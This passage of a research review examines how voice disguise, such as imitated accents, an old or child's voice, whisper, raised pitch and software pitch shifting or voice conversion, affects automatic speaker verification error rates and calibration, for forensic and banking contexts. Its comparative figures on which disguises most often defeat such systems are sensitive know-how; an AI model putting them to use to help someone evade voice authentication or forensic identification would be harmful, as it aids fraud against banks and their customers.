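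The sensors also made people lisp, and one Finnish man could not produce a rolled *r* in either language. That could limit an imitation, since all three Swedish imitators in the earlier pilot study changed their *r*, among other sounds. The speakers wore the sensors during enrolment too, so both recordings in a comparison had the same kind of distortion. It is hard to say whether this made the speakers easier or harder to recognise.

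Several things made the task easier than it would be in a criminal case. The speakers sat in a soundproof booth, used one good microphone and finished within 45 to 75 minutes. Hopponen and colleagues then used software to remove the articulograph's electrical noise from the recordings. A forensic examiner may have to compare a poor telephone call with an interview recorded months later. But the very short sentences probably made recognition harder. Reuter and Jessen report an EER of 0.90% for the same network on VoxCeleb1, so its error rate on FROST-EMA was several times as high even without imitated accents.

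The speakers also had no reason to avoid recognition. Hopponen and colleagues asked them to imitate an accent, whereas a blackmailer might also change their pitch or voice quality. But the speakers had an advantage over many imitators because they spoke the language whose accent they were copying.

Even with 18 speakers, the experiment provides some evidence that a fake accent doesn't usually defeat this kind of system, because the EERs should otherwise have risen much further. It is less informative about exceptional imitators, and it can't establish whether a fake accent typically raises the EER slightly or not at all.

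### Why the results do not give a rejection rate

We can't tell from the FROST-EMA results how many genuine customers a bank's system would reject if they put on an accent. Each condition's EER is calculated at its own threshold, while a bank keeps its threshold fixed.

The women's results show how much this could matter. If same-speaker and different-speaker scores both follow bell curves of equal width, an imitated accent could raise the EER from 5.17%, the figure for ordinary native speech, to 6.50% in many ways. The table gives three invented examples in which the bank keeps the threshold that gave the 5.17% EER. Falls in score are measured in standard deviations.

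| Fall in different-speaker scores | Fall in same-speaker scores | New EER | False rejections at the old threshold | False acceptances at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 6.5% | 8% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 6.5% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 1.0 | 1.23 | 6.5% | 34% | 0.4% |

The same EER could therefore mean that the system rejects one genuine speaker in twelve or one in three. A researcher would need either the scores or the error rates at the threshold from the native-language test to tell which, but Hopponen and colleagues report neither.

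A fall of one standard deviation is plausible, at least when the language changes. Reuter and Jessen compared five-second recordings of read speech from many languages. Pairs of different Russian women had an average score of 0.293, while pairs of one Russian and one Swedish woman averaged 0.114. The difference, 0.179, is about one and a half times the usual spread of scores in comparisons between Russian and other languages. An imitated accent may have a much smaller effect, since the speaker is still speaking the same language, but nobody appears to have measured it.

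The effect could differ again at the stricter threshold of a bank that wants to let very few impostors through.

### What imitators do with their tongues

Articulography may eventually help explain why some imitations confuse the software and others do not. Hopponen and colleagues give a first example from a 21-year-old Finnish woman with excellent Russian. They tracked her tongue during [æ], a vowel similar to the one in English "cat", in three recordings:

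- the Finnish word *hätä* ("distress") in her normal voice
- the same word with an imitated Russian accent
- the Russian word for "five", roughly *pyat*

In the Russian word, her tongue moved backwards and then forwards. The formants shifted too, which suggests she produced either a diphthong or a short *y* sound before the vowel. Hopponen and colleagues therefore think a genuine foreign accent may involve movements that don't occur in native speech or in an imitation.

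The comparison is too limited to show this. The Russian word has "soft" consonants, made with the tongue raised towards the palate, on both sides of the vowel, so the movement may come from the word rather than the woman's accent. The recordings also come from only one speaker, and Hopponen and colleagues present them as an illustration. They did not test whether the tongue movements were related to her verification scores.

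An earlier pilot study did combine articulatory data with speaker verification results. In *Articulation During Voice Disguise*, Tavi, Kinnunen and colleagues (2021) recorded the tongue movements of four people speaking normally and imitating foreign accents. They compared whole movement curves using functional t-tests, which can show when during a sound the two ways of speaking diverge, and considered these differences alongside the performance of an x-vector system. This design could show which movements tend to accompany low scores, but four speakers are too few to usefully estimate how often imitators escape recognition.

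Researchers have continued to use the FROST-EMA recordings, mainly to study articulation. In *How Bilingual Are SSL Speech Models?*, Pollio San Pedro, Kinnunen and colleagues (2026) tested whether large speech networks retain information about how a sound was made. They trained a simple linear model to predict tongue and lip positions from a network's internal values, then tested it on speakers who were not in the training data.

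The predictions remained fairly accurate for fake accents. Averaged over ten sensor measurements, the correlation between predicted and actual movements fell from 0.63 to 0.58 for the Finns and from 0.65 to 0.63 for the Russian speakers. The network could therefore still recover much of what the imitators were doing with their mouths. Pollio San Pedro and colleagues did not test whether a speaker verification system could use that information to recognize a speaker despite a fake accent.

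In *Beyond Speaker Independence*, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026) also predicted tongue and lip movements from the FROST-EMA recordings. They used only ordinary native speech and left the accented recordings for future work.

### Other tests of accents and dialects

Evidence from other experiments is sparse. *Dialect imitations in speaker recognition* (Farrús, Eriksson and colleagues, 2006) examined regional accents, a closely related problem, but it predates i-vectors and neural embeddings, so its results can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The American disguise experiment also covered accents, but mixed with other disguises. Hughes, Wormald and colleagues (2023) included accent guises in a set of heavily controlled recordings.

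A person who speaks two dialects presents a slightly different problem, because they need not imitate anything and so may switch more consistently than someone putting on a dialect. Möller, Skarnitzl and colleagues (2026) are studying such speakers in *One Speaker, Multiple Dialects*, a project on forensic cases in which one recording contains standard speech and the other contains dialect.

Large benchmarks have not shown how imitating a foreign accent affects error rates. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) assembles results from 17 experiments and 12 neural models, covering conditions such as noise, emotion and age. It includes English spoken with genuine foreign accents, but the native English used for comparison came from a different collection of recordings. Differences in microphones, rooms or speaking tasks could equally have produced the difference in error rates,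 so Kamel and colleagues do not attribute it to accent.

FROST-EMA contains recordings of the same people with and without the accent. A larger experiment would need to keep this feature, because otherwise errors caused by the recordings might be mistaken for an effect of the accent.

### Comparison with a real change of language

Many more people have been recorded speaking two languages than imitating an accent. The bilingual recordings are a useful comparison because the sounds, rhythm and words change while the speaker stays the same. They also show whether a system relies on how people speak as well as on the voice itself.

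A genuine accent appears to help a system tell two people apart. *Non-native Speaker Verification for Spoken Language Assessment* (2019) examined recordings from English tests taken by people with many different native languages. Equal error rates rose when the impostors shared attributes such as sex, level of English and native language with the genuine speaker, and were highest when all three matched. Someone who fakes an accent therefore changes a cue that may otherwise help to identify them.

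But changing languages removes only part of the similarity between two recordings of one person. Xu, Li and colleagues tested 18 neural models on ten women who had spoken both Cantonese and English from an early age (*Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations*, 2026). Each woman contributed two phrases in each language, all less than two seconds long.

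Xu and colleagues compared cosine scores for pairs of phrases spoken by the same woman with scores for pairs spoken by two different women. Same-woman pairs scored higher by an average of 0.21 when both phrases were in English, 0.19 when both were in Cantonese, and 0.16 when one was in each language. Switching language therefore reduced the gap by roughly a fifth. Further training on about nine hours of Cantonese did not significantly widen the gap.

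These results can't be converted into an error rate, because a difference between averages does not show how much the scores overlap. The test was also narrow, with ten women and a handful of festive greetings. Still, the direction of the difference is what one would expect from FROST-EMA, in that a change in pronunciation makes the speaker less similar to their usual voice but not unrecognisable.

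A larger experiment shows why that may not be enough for a court. Nuttall, Harrison and Hughes (2023), in *Automatic Speaker Recognition performance with matched and mismatched female bilingual speech data*, studied 88 Canadian women who spoke English and French. They tested Phonexia Voice Inspector, a forensic x-vector program with PLDA scoring, on 44 of the women and calibrated it on the other 44. All the recordings were studio-quality read speech. Each test produced 44 same-speaker scores and 1,892 different-speaker scores.

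Nuttall and colleagues tried every combination of languages for the known and questioned recordings, in both the test and calibration material. The table shows the full Cllr for each combination, followed by Cllr-min, the discrimination loss. In each pair, the language of the known recording comes first.

| Test recordings | Calibrated on English–English | Calibrated on French–French | Calibrated on English–French | Calibrated on French–English | Cllr-min |
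|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–English | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0540 | 0.1152 | 0 |
| French–French | 0.0074 | 0.0071 | 0.2206 | 0.4066 | 0 |
| English–French | 0.0006 | 0.0023 | 0.0738 | 0.1487 | 0 |
| French–English | 2.2557 | 1.2312 | 0.1103 | 0.0731 | 0.034 |

The system separated the speakers perfectly in three of the four test conditions and almost perfectly in the fourth. Changing language appears to matter little if separation is the only measure.

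For a French known recording and an English questioned one, however, Cllr reached 2.26 with English-only calibration, far above the value of 1 for an uninformative system. This was mostly due to same-speaker pairs whose likelihood ratios strongly favoured different speakers. With calibration recordings in the same two languages as the test, Cllr fell to 0.07. The software could still recognise the women, but it needed suitable calibration recordings to express the strength of the evidence correctly.

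The direction of the language change mattered, for reasons that remain unclear. When the known recording was in English and the questioned one in French, English-only calibration produced the lowest Cllr in the experiment, and calibration with the correct pair of languages did worse. Nuttall and colleagues call this unusual and recommend further tests. Until somebody explains it, an examiner can't assume that a correction developed for one direction will work in the other.

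Watt and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern with genuine accents. Using reference speakers with a different accent did not noticeably reduce the system's ability to tell people apart, but it made the likelihood ratios less well calibrated. It also strengthened the same-speaker evidence, because two recordings with the same accent looked unusually alike compared with the reference speakers.

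That last effect need not occur with an imitated accent, because the suspect's known recording will usually be in their ordinary voice. The fake accent then makes the two recordings less alike. It can also mislead the examiner into choosing the wrong reference population, which may introduce an error in addition to any fall in the score.

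## What happens to error rates under other kinds of disguise?

Several other disguises have raised error rates much more than imitated accents did in FROST-EMA. When 60 Finns tried to sound old or like a child, the equal error rate (EER) of an x-vector system rose from under 2% to between 15% and 25%. In a smaller Polish test, an older system did worse than chance when speakers raised their pitch.

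These experiments all date from before 2025 and tested systems older than the ECAPA-TDNN network in FROST-EMA. Their error rates are therefore out of date, but they can still show which disguises cause the most errors.

### When speakers choose their own disguise

The oldest of these experiments is the clearest example of how much can be missed by looking only at the EER. Kajarekar and colleagues had each of their 32 American speakers chat, as if on the telephone, with an experimenter hidden behind a one-way mirror. Each conversation was about films, food or holidays and lasted about five minutes, of which the speaker talked for about two and a half. Each person did this twice in their ordinary voice and two or three times in disguise. Besides the changes of pitch and accent already described, the disguises included a stutter and impressions of a pirate and Kermit the Frog.

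The system was a GMM-UBM with 2,048 Gaussians. Its EER was 0.05% on ordinary speech, but rose to 7.46% when Kajarekar and colleagues compared ordinary recordings with disguised ones. They then applied the threshold from the ordinary recordings to the disguised ones, which few researchers do. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Threshold for the disguised test | Same-speaker pairs rejected | Different-speaker pairs accepted |
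|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the disguised test itself | 7.33% (11 of 150) | 7.60% (184 of 2,421) |
| Carried over from ordinary speech | 39.3% (59 of 150) | 0% (0 of 2,421) |

At the threshold that an operator who didn't suspect disguise would have used, disguise defeated the system about two times in five, far more often than the one time in 13 that an EER of 7.46% suggests.

Disguise pushed many same-speaker scores below the old threshold, but most of those were still higher than the scores of most different-speaker pairs. With a lower threshold, the system accepts 48 of the 59 rejected same-speaker pairs, but it also accepts 184 pairs of different people. A bank could lower its threshold this way only if it already suspected a disguise, and it would then accept about one impostor in 13.

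Kajarekar and colleagues conclude that about 40% of speakers can fool the system, but their figure is a share of comparisons, not of speakers. They seem to have compared each disguised recording with both of the speaker's ordinary ones, so a person with three disguises could account for six rejections. The 59 rejections might all come from about ten people the system rejected every time, or they might be spread over all 32. Kajarekar and colleagues also write that training the system on disguised voices would cut the error rate to a fifth, but they did not test this because they changed only the threshold.

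Two and a half minutes is a lot of speech for a threatening call. Kajarekar and colleagues repeated the test with shorter extracts, again fitting the threshold to each test.

| Speech in each recording | EER, ordinary voice | EER, disguised voice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 21.9% | 31.8% |
| 10 seconds | 10.9% | 20.7% |
| 15 seconds | 7.8% | 20.7% |
| 20 seconds | 6.2% | 17.5% |
| 150 seconds | 0.05% | 7.46% |

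Cutting ordinary speech to 20 seconds raised the EER almost as much as disguising two and a half minutes of it. Disguise also added roughly another 10 to 13 percentage points at each of the shorter lengths. Results on single sentences in FROST-EMA suggest that modern systems need much less speech, so these figures are out of date, particularly those for ordinary voices.

Kajarekar and colleagues also ran a pilot with 25 listeners who did not know the speakers. The listeners heard two clips of about five seconds each and decided whether the same person had spoken both. They could ask for more speech, up to 20 seconds. On ordinary voices, the software's error rate was near the cutoff for the best quarter of listeners. On disguised voices, very few listeners did as well as the software. The comparison favours the software because its EER depends on a threshold chosen using the correct answers.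 The listeners had no such help, although they knew that half the pairs came from the same speaker.

### Which disguises caused the most errors

The American results combine all the disguises, so they can't show whether talking like a pirate caused more errors than whispering. *Effect of deliberate and non-deliberate natural voice disguise on speaker recognition performance* (Staroniewicz, 2021) tested eight disguises separately. Eight women and eight men read Polish sentences in their normal voices and then in each disguise. The system learned each normal voice from 20 to 30 seconds of speech, and each test recording was a single sentence. Although the study is from 2021, the system was a Gaussian mixture model, the oldest of the four generations.

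| Disguise | EER |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00% |
| Slower speech | 6.32% |
| Lowered pitch | 7.29% |
| Faster speech | 10.49% |
| Clenched jaws | 14.68% |
| Pinched nostrils | 16.88% |
| American accent | 18.75% |
| Whisper | 38.26% |
| Raised pitch | 58.33% |

The EER for raised pitch is higher than the 50% that guessing would give, so a sentence in a raised voice tended to fit other people's models better than the speaker's own. Perhaps the men's raised voices resembled the women's ordinary ones, but Staroniewicz does not report results for men and women separately.

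Lowering the pitch had little effect on error rates by comparison. Staroniewicz points out that people can raise their pitch much further than they can lower it, so lowering it is also a smaller change.

With only 16 speakers, the middle of the ranking is unreliable. Each speaker contributed six test sentences per disguise, so each disguise was tested on 96 sentences. If every sentence counted once, the American accent caused about 18 errors and pinched nostrils about 16, a difference that one person could produce. Raised pitch and whisper caused far more errors than the rest, about 56 and 37.

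The accent result is the most surprising, because imitated accents raised the EER only slightly in FROST-EMA. That experiment's much newer network or the sensors its speakers wore may explain the difference. Staroniewicz's figure at least shows that an accent alone could seriously increase an old system's error rate, even when the speaker kept to their own language.

An earlier Chinese test had the opposite result for foreign accents. Zhang and Tan's *Voice disguise and automatic speaker recognition* (2008) examined a forensic system from Tsinghua University, which held recordings of more than 2,000 speakers. According to a summary on a personal blog, Chao Zhang's *Research Topic* (2018), recognition rates fell significantly for every disguise except a foreign accent. Pinched nostrils had an especially large effect, and some speakers were much better at disguise than others. The summary is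 second-hand and gives no error rates, so it is weaker evidence than the Polish figures. Still, the results for accents differ so much that neither test can settle how older systems coped with them.

Staroniewicz also tested changes of voice that speakers don't usually choose. In a separate set of recordings, 13 people acted six emotions while saying everyday sentences that lasted about a second. The EER was 0.70% in a neutral voice and ranged from 0.95% for sadness to 2.25% for surprise. Every deliberate disguise in the other test led to a much higher EER than any of these, though acted emotions may differ from real ones.

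### Trying to sound old or like a child

The most thorough work on human disguise comes from the University of Eastern Finland. Its researchers recorded 31 women and 29 men, aged 18 to 73, reading 13 sentences in their ordinary voices, then as an old person and as a child. The speakers repeated all three readings in a second session, so the collection, called AVOID, contains 78 sentences per person. Because everyone was asked for the same two disguises, the results are easier to compare than if each person had invented their own, though speakers could still decide how an old person or a child sounds.

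The group has published several analyses of these recordings. The first, *Age-Related Voice Disguise and its Impact on Speaker Verification Accuracy* (González Hautamäki, Sahidullah and colleagues, 2016), found that when speakers tried to sound old, the EER of an i-vector system rose fivefold for women and sevenfold for men. When they tried to sound young, it rose sixfold for women and elevenfold for men.

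*Perceptual Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Voice Disguise by Age Modification* (González Hautamäki, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2018) gives the underlying percentages. For women, the EER was 5.05% in their ordinary voice, 24.38% when they tried to sound old and 31.68% when they tried to sound like a child. For men, the corresponding rates were 2.82%, 19.45% and 30.10%.

González Hautamäki, Hautamäki and Kinnunen (2019), in *On the limits of automatic speaker verification*, then ran an i-vector and an x-vector system on the same speakers. Their i-vector figures differ from the earlier ones by at most 1.2 percentage points. Both systems modelled each speaker's ordinary voice, used PLDA scoring and had thresholds fitted to each test.

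| Test voice | Women, i-vector | Women, x-vector | Men, i-vector | Men, x-vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.68% | 1.73% | 2.96% | 1.59% |
| Old | 24.23% | 17.12% | 18.78% | 15.12% |
| Child | 32.90% | 17.62% | 29.06% | 25.46% |

The x-vector system made fewer errors than the i-vector system in every condition, and disguise added fewer percentage points to its EER in all four comparisons. But its EER rose by a factor of 10 to 16, more than the i-vector system's did. González Hautamäki and colleagues describe this as a larger relative degradation, which is accurate but easy to misread, because a system that makes very few errors on ordinary speech will show a large multiple even if disguise adds only a moderate number.

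The newer system's advantage shrank, however, when people disguised their voices. On ordinary speech, it cut the EER by 70% for women and 46% for men. When speakers imitated an old person, the reduction was 29% for women and 19% for men, and when they imitated a child, it was 46% for women and 12% for men. The two systems came from unrelated software, so the difference may not be due to the embeddings alone. Even so, a laboratory that buys a new system because it halves the error rate on ordinary speech should not expect the same improvement on disguised speech.

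A child's voice was usually the more effective disguise, though for women tested with x-vectors, the choice between the two voices made almost no difference. Most people raised their pitch to sound like a child, and González Hautamäki and colleagues found that the change in average pitch was the best single predictor of a low score. The disguise could work even when it was unconvincing. Listeners thought most of the men imitating children were older than they really were, yet the x-vector system handled this disguise worst.

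### What happens at a fixed threshold

The Finnish EERs understate the number of false rejections for the same reason as the American one. The 2019 analysis does not give the rejection rate at a threshold chosen beforehand, but it gives enough information to estimate where the scores fell.

González Hautamäki and colleagues calibrated the i-vector scores on ordinary speech only and applied that calibration to every condition. They expressed each result as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so positive values favour the same speaker and negative values favour different speakers. A statistical model gave the typical value for ordinary same-speaker pairs and the average fall for each disguise. Subtracting the fall from the typical value gives the figures below.

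| Average score of same-speaker pairs | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voice | +4.42 | +7.03 |
| Old voice | −1.55 | −1.01 |
| Child's voice | −3.97 | −3.99 |

All four averages for disguised speech are below zero. If the scores in each condition are spread about evenly around their average, a system that accepts a caller whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1 (a score above zero) would reject more than half of the genuine speakers in all four conditions. A stricter threshold would reject even more. The EERs for the same i-vector system and disguises were between 19% and 33%.

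The fall in score also varied widely between speakers. Among men using a child's voice, it averaged 11.02, with a standard deviation between speakers of 5.99. For about two-thirds of the men, the fall would then lie between about 5 and 17. The typical man's score would still be above zero after a fall of 5, but far below it after a fall of 17. Nobody can therefore predict from these results how much a particular man's score will drop when he imitates a child. The women varied less, with an average fall of 8.39 and a standard deviation of 2.83.

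All 60 speakers read aloud into good microphones, and the recordings were clean. Telephone noise would probably have made the scores worse. But the speakers had been told to sound very different from themselves, and a real offender may prefer a milder disguise that doesn't arouse suspicion. Kinnunen said in an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Automatic Speaker Verification Systems Can Be Fooled by Disguising Your Voice* that the systems the group had tested were probably not far from commercial ones. He and González Hautamäki also said they knew of no case in which a criminal had fooled such a system by disguise or mimicry.

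### Disguise by software

People who alter their own voices change several things at once, and no two do it alike. Software can apply the same change to every recording and leave the words, the microphone and the room as they were. Skarnitzl, Asiaee and Nourbakhsh, in *Tuning the performance of automatic speaker recognition in different conditions*, used software to simulate a disguise in recordings from two collections, each with 100 men, one Czech and one Persian. They raised the fundamental frequency by four semitones, for example from 110 to about 139 hertz. They also raised the resonances by 8%, which is the effect of shortening a 17-centimetre vocal tract by a little over a centimetre. Together, these changes roughly imitate a man who speaks in a higher voice and lifts his larynx.

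An i-vector version of VOCALISE had a lower equal error rate for the Persian speakers than for the Czech speakers on unaltered speech, but a higher one on altered speech. A laboratory therefore can't assume that the group of speakers its system handles best on unaltered speech will also be the group it handles best on disguised speech.

Skarnitzl and colleagues also tried two ways of tuning the software. Condition adaptation adjusts the system using recordings made in conditions like those of the case, and reference normalisation rescales the scores against a cohort of other speakers. Both improved recognition overall. However, the simulated disguise was the same for every speaker, which makes suitable tuning material easier to collect than in a case where the examiner doesn't know how the speaker disguised their voice.

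Anybody with an audio editor can also disguise a voice with software. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2020) tested three kinds of software disguise on i-vector and x-vector systems in *When Automatic Voice Disguise Meets Automatic Speaker Verification*. Pitch scaling shifts the voice up or down by as much as 11 semitones, enough to raise a 120-hertz voice to 227 hertz. Frequency warping stretches parts of the spectrum unevenly, as though the vocal tract had changed length. Voice conversion makes the speech resemble another person's, here only to hide the original speaker. For the first two, Zheng and colleagues altered recordings of 40 celebrities from VoxCeleb1 and drew 10,000 pairs. For voice conversion, they had only eight original speakers and 1,600 pairs.

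They also tried to undo the disguise. Their program shifts the disguised recording back by every possible number of semitones, compares each of the 23 versions with the known speaker's recording, and keeps the best match. A second version does the same with frequency warping. The table gives the x-vector system's EERs, and the last column shows the EER after the better of the two repairs.

| Software disguise | EER, disguised | EER, after the best repair |
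|---|---|---|
| Pitch scaling | 38.84% | 7.10% |
| Frequency warping | 34.40% | 18.54% |
| Voice conversion | 43.91% | 43.54% |

The same system had an EER of 2.06% on undisguised VoxCeleb1 recordings, although with a different list of pairs. Pitch scaling therefore raised the error rate greatly, but most of the increase was reversible because a single number describes the whole change. A simpler method, which estimated the shift from the average pitch of the two recordings, only reduced the EER to 31%. Voice conversion has no such number to search for, and trying to reverse it barely lowered the EER.

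The 38.84% error rate for pitch scaling is an average over all the shifts, including no shift. Errors increased quickly with the size of the shift, so a small one would produce a much lower error rate. Upward shifts were also harder to undo than downward ones because they push the highest frequencies out of the recording.

The repair also gives a recording of somebody else 23 chances to resemble the known speaker, and Zheng and colleagues found that it made recognition worse when there was little or no disguise. An examiner who used this search in a case would first have to run it on many pairs of recordings from different people to know how much weight to give a good match.

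### How far these results apply to current systems

Newer networks probably make fewer errors on disguised voices than the 2019 x-vector system, given how consistently that system improved on its predecessor, but how many fewer is uncertain. FROST-EMA tested a newer network on imitated accents, but its results don't show how that network would handle falsetto, whisper or an imitated child's voice.

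The 2023 experiment by Hughes and colleagues comes closer, because it covered disguises and other vocal settings as well as accents. Performance was generally excellent when both recordings had the same setting, except with whisper. An unusual voice is therefore not necessarily difficult for the software. Most of the loss in performance seems to occur when only one recording is disguised, which is the usual situation in a criminal case.

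Forensic researchers have recently appeared to be more interested in artificial voices than in disguised ones. IAFPA (2026), the book of abstracts from the annual conference of the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics, lists 21 talks and 29 posters. Five of the titles mention deepfakes, and none mentions voice disguise. One talk, by Fletcher and Lo, is about accent imitation, but its title refers to how people perceive a speaker's identity, not how software does. A presentation can cover disguise without naming it in the title, so the programme shows only where attention is going. Few studies seem to have tested current networks on people who are really disguising their voices, and the 2019 Finnish figures remain the most detailed in this report for any neural system.

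The table lists the main error rates. Only one experiment tested disguised speech using the threshold set for ordinary speech. The rates come from different recordings, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than those between rows.

| Study | Speakers | System | Disguise | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kajarekar and colleagues, 2006 | 32 | GMM-UBM | Speaker's choice | Fitted to each test | EER from 0.05% to 7.46% |
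| Kajarekar and colleagues, 2006 | 32 | GMM-UBM | Speaker's choice | Set on ordinary speech | 39.3% false rejections, no false acceptances |
| Staroniewicz, 2021 | 16 | Gaussian mixture model | American accent | Fitted to each test | EER from 0% to 18.75% |
| Staroniewicz, 2021 | 16 | Gaussian mixture model | Seven others | Fitted to each test | EER from 0% to between 6.32% (slower speech) and 58.33% (raised pitch) |
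| González Hautamäki and colleagues, 2019 | 60 | i-vector | Old or child's voice | Fitted to each test | Women: EER from 5.68% to 24.23% (old) and 32.90% (child). Men: from 2.96% to 18.78% and 29.06% |
| González Hautamäki and colleagues, 2019 | 60 | x-vector | Old or child's voice | Fitted to each test | Women: EER from 1.73% to 17.12% (old) and 17.62% (child). Men: from 1.59% to 15.12% and 25.46% |
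| Zheng and colleagues, 2020 | 40 | x-vector | Pitch-scaling software | Fitted to each test | EER of 38.84%, or 7.10% after repair |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2020 | 8 | x-vector | Voice conversion | Fitted to each test | EER of 43.91%, or 43.54% after repair |

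## Why do some vocal changes disturb the system more than others?

Whispering, raising the pitch and imitating a child have caused far more errors than speaking slowly or, in most tests, putting on an accent. The main reason seems to be how much of the speech a change affects. An accent alters some sounds some of the time, while a whisper or a lowered larynx alters nearly everything a person says. The effect of raising the pitch is harder to explain, because the systems don't measure pitch directly.

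### Why a change held throughout has more effect

An x-vector network pools its internal values over the whole recording, so a vocal change usually has a larger effect if it alters more slices of speech.

Suppose one of those values has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 over a minute of ordinary speech, or about 6,000 slices. A posture that adds 1 to every slice raises the mean to 1. An accent that adds 2 to 15% of the slices and leaves the rest unchanged raises the mean only to 0.3 and the standard deviation to about 3.08. In this example, the accent changes the affected sounds twice as much as the posture does, but moves the mean less than a third as far.

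Subtracting each coefficient's average removes the constant effect of a telephone line, but a constant posture, unlike a telephone line, moves the resonances of the vocal tract. A plain tube 17.5 centimetres long, a rough model of a man's vocal tract, resonates at about 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz. If he lowers his larynx by a centimetre, the resonances fall to about 473, 1,419 and 2,365 hertz. Each moves by a different amount, and they start from different frequencies in every vowel, so no single subtraction can undo the change.

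Training probably matters as well. The network learns to ignore differences that often occur between recordings of the same person, and PLDA estimates how much one person's voice normally varies. Neither can properly account for a kind of speech that is rare in the training data, such as prolonged whispering.

### Seventeen ways of speaking

In *Automatic speaker recognition with variation across vocal conditions*, Hughes, Wormald and colleagues (2023) recorded six male phoneticians who could change one aspect of their voice at a time. The speakers ranged from a PhD student to an emeritus professor. Each man read the same passage in his modal (ordinary) voice and in 16 other ways, three times in each of three sessions at least a week apart. They wore a headband microphone in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs echoes.

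Hughes and colleagues used the x-vector version of VOCALISE 2021, with PLDA scoring. They calibrated it only on modal speech from 20 other speakers aged 18 to 25, as a laboratory might if it made no allowance for disguise. They then compared recordings from different sessions, which gave 618 same-speaker and 3,090 different-speaker scores for each pair of conditions. The table shows the results when one of the two recordings was in modal voice.

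| Cllr against modal voice | Way of speaking |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Whisper, high pitch, lowered larynx |
| 0.5 to 1 | Pen between the teeth, pinched nose, tongue held back, tongue tip curled back (retroflex) |
| Below 0.5 | Accent guises, low pitch, fast, monotone, lively, breathy, creaky, tongue held forward |

The accent guises were Received Pronunciation, Geordie, Manchester, Yorkshire and New York. They change vowels, consonants and intonation together, yet they disturbed the system less than moving the larynx while trying to keep everything else the same. This is good evidence that the number of features a speaker changes matters less than how far the overall spectrum shifts.

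It is weaker evidence about foreign accents, because all five guises were native accents of English, performed by experts in ideal recording conditions. A phonetician can change an accent without altering much else, whereas an untrained speaker might also tense the throat or shift the pitch, or might barely change the accent at all. FROST-EMA, which did test foreign accents, points in the same direction, but it had only 18 speakers.

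Not every posture held throughout causes trouble. Among the four supralaryngeal settings, holding the tongue forward was the exception, with a Cllr below 0.5. Hughes and colleagues attribute such differences to the amount of spectral change, but they report no spectral measurements that would test this.

Poor calibration caused most of the drop in performance. For every pairing of two different ways of speaking, the discrimination loss (Cllr-min) stayed below 0.6, while the calibration loss (Cllr-cal) was above 1 for many of them. Scores fell for both same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, so the system could still separate the men to some extent, but many same-speaker comparisons gave likelihood ratios that favoured different speakers.

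Whisper was the worst case. It lacks the regular pulses of voiced speech from beginning to end. Comparing whisper with any other way of speaking gave a Cllr above 2. When both recordings were whispered, Cllr-min was only 0.07, but Cllr-cal was 0.91, so the total Cllr was close to that of a system that provides no information.

Newer networks make fewer errors on whispered speech. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (2026) reports equal error rates (EERs) of 29.93% for an x-vector system, 13.72% for ECAPA-TDNN and 7.76% for the more recent ReDimNet-B6 on a mix of normal and whispered recordings. When normal recordings were compared with whispered ones, ReDimNet-B6 had an EER of 6.77%, which fell to 5.27% after extra training aimed at whisper. These rates don't measure calibration, because the thresholds were fitted to each test, but they suggest that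 the 2023 results overstate how badly whisper affects the best current systems.

### How the embeddings move

*Sensitivity of x-vectors and automatic speaker recognition scores to vocal variation* (Wormald, Foulkes and colleagues, 2023) examines an earlier stage of the same process, the embeddings and raw scores before any calibration. The data cover two of the phoneticians and 24 ways of speaking, with more than 200 recordings per man.

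A t-SNE plot shows the 512-number embeddings in two dimensions, keeping similar ones close together where possible. For one of the men, low pitch, lowered larynx and a tongue held back fell in the same area, while breathy voice and whisper lay apart from everything else. Ways of speaking that sound alike to a phonetician therefore tended to produce similar embeddings. However, distances across a t-SNE plot are unreliable, so the raw scores are a better guide to how far each change moved the embedding.

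The ranking by score was much the same as in the later study. Comparisons between modal voice and an accent guise scored about as high as comparisons between two modal recordings. Supralaryngeal settings, especially a lowered larynx and a tongue held back, usually lowered the scores the most.

The one exception among the accents was a foreign accent put on by one of the men. Three of his recordings were well away from the others. In those three, he had lowered his larynx further, made his voice harsh and pulled his tongue back somewhat. In his other attempts at the accent, he sounded breathier and higher. His foreign-accent scores were also further from his modal scores than his scores for other accents were.

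This evidence comes from only one man, but it suggests why an average for "imitated accents" could be misleading. Two people may imitate the same accent, one by changing a few consonants and the other by also changing the posture of the whole vocal tract. The mechanism described above implies that the second imitation would lower the score much more.

### Does pitch matter, or the larynx?

The Finnish results on people imitating old people and children seem to contradict the phoneticians' results. González Hautamäki and colleagues found that a change in fundamental frequency (f0) was the most harmful single factor, even though both of their systems took only MFCCs as input, not f0.

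The researchers measured how far each pair of same-speaker recordings differed in the average frequencies and bandwidths of the first four formants, six statistics of f0, and speech rate. They then built regression models of the scores, adding at each step the measurement that most improved the fit. The difference in average f0 was added first for both sexes and both systems, except in one case where it was median f0. Formant measurements came next. In the final x-vector model, with two formant measurements held constant, a 10-hertz difference in f0 went with a fall in the log-likelihood-ratio score of 1.1 for women and 1.3 for men.

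The model fitted disguised speech better than ordinary speech. For the x-vector system, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.57 for women and 0.67 for men in their ordinary voices, and at 0.80 to 0.92 in the disguises. A large acoustic change therefore explains a low score quite well, but much of the variation in scores for ordinary speech has other causes.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that this can be reconciled with their own results because people who raise their pitch a long way often raise the larynx as well. The system may then be reacting to the resulting shift in the formants rather than to the higher pitch itself.

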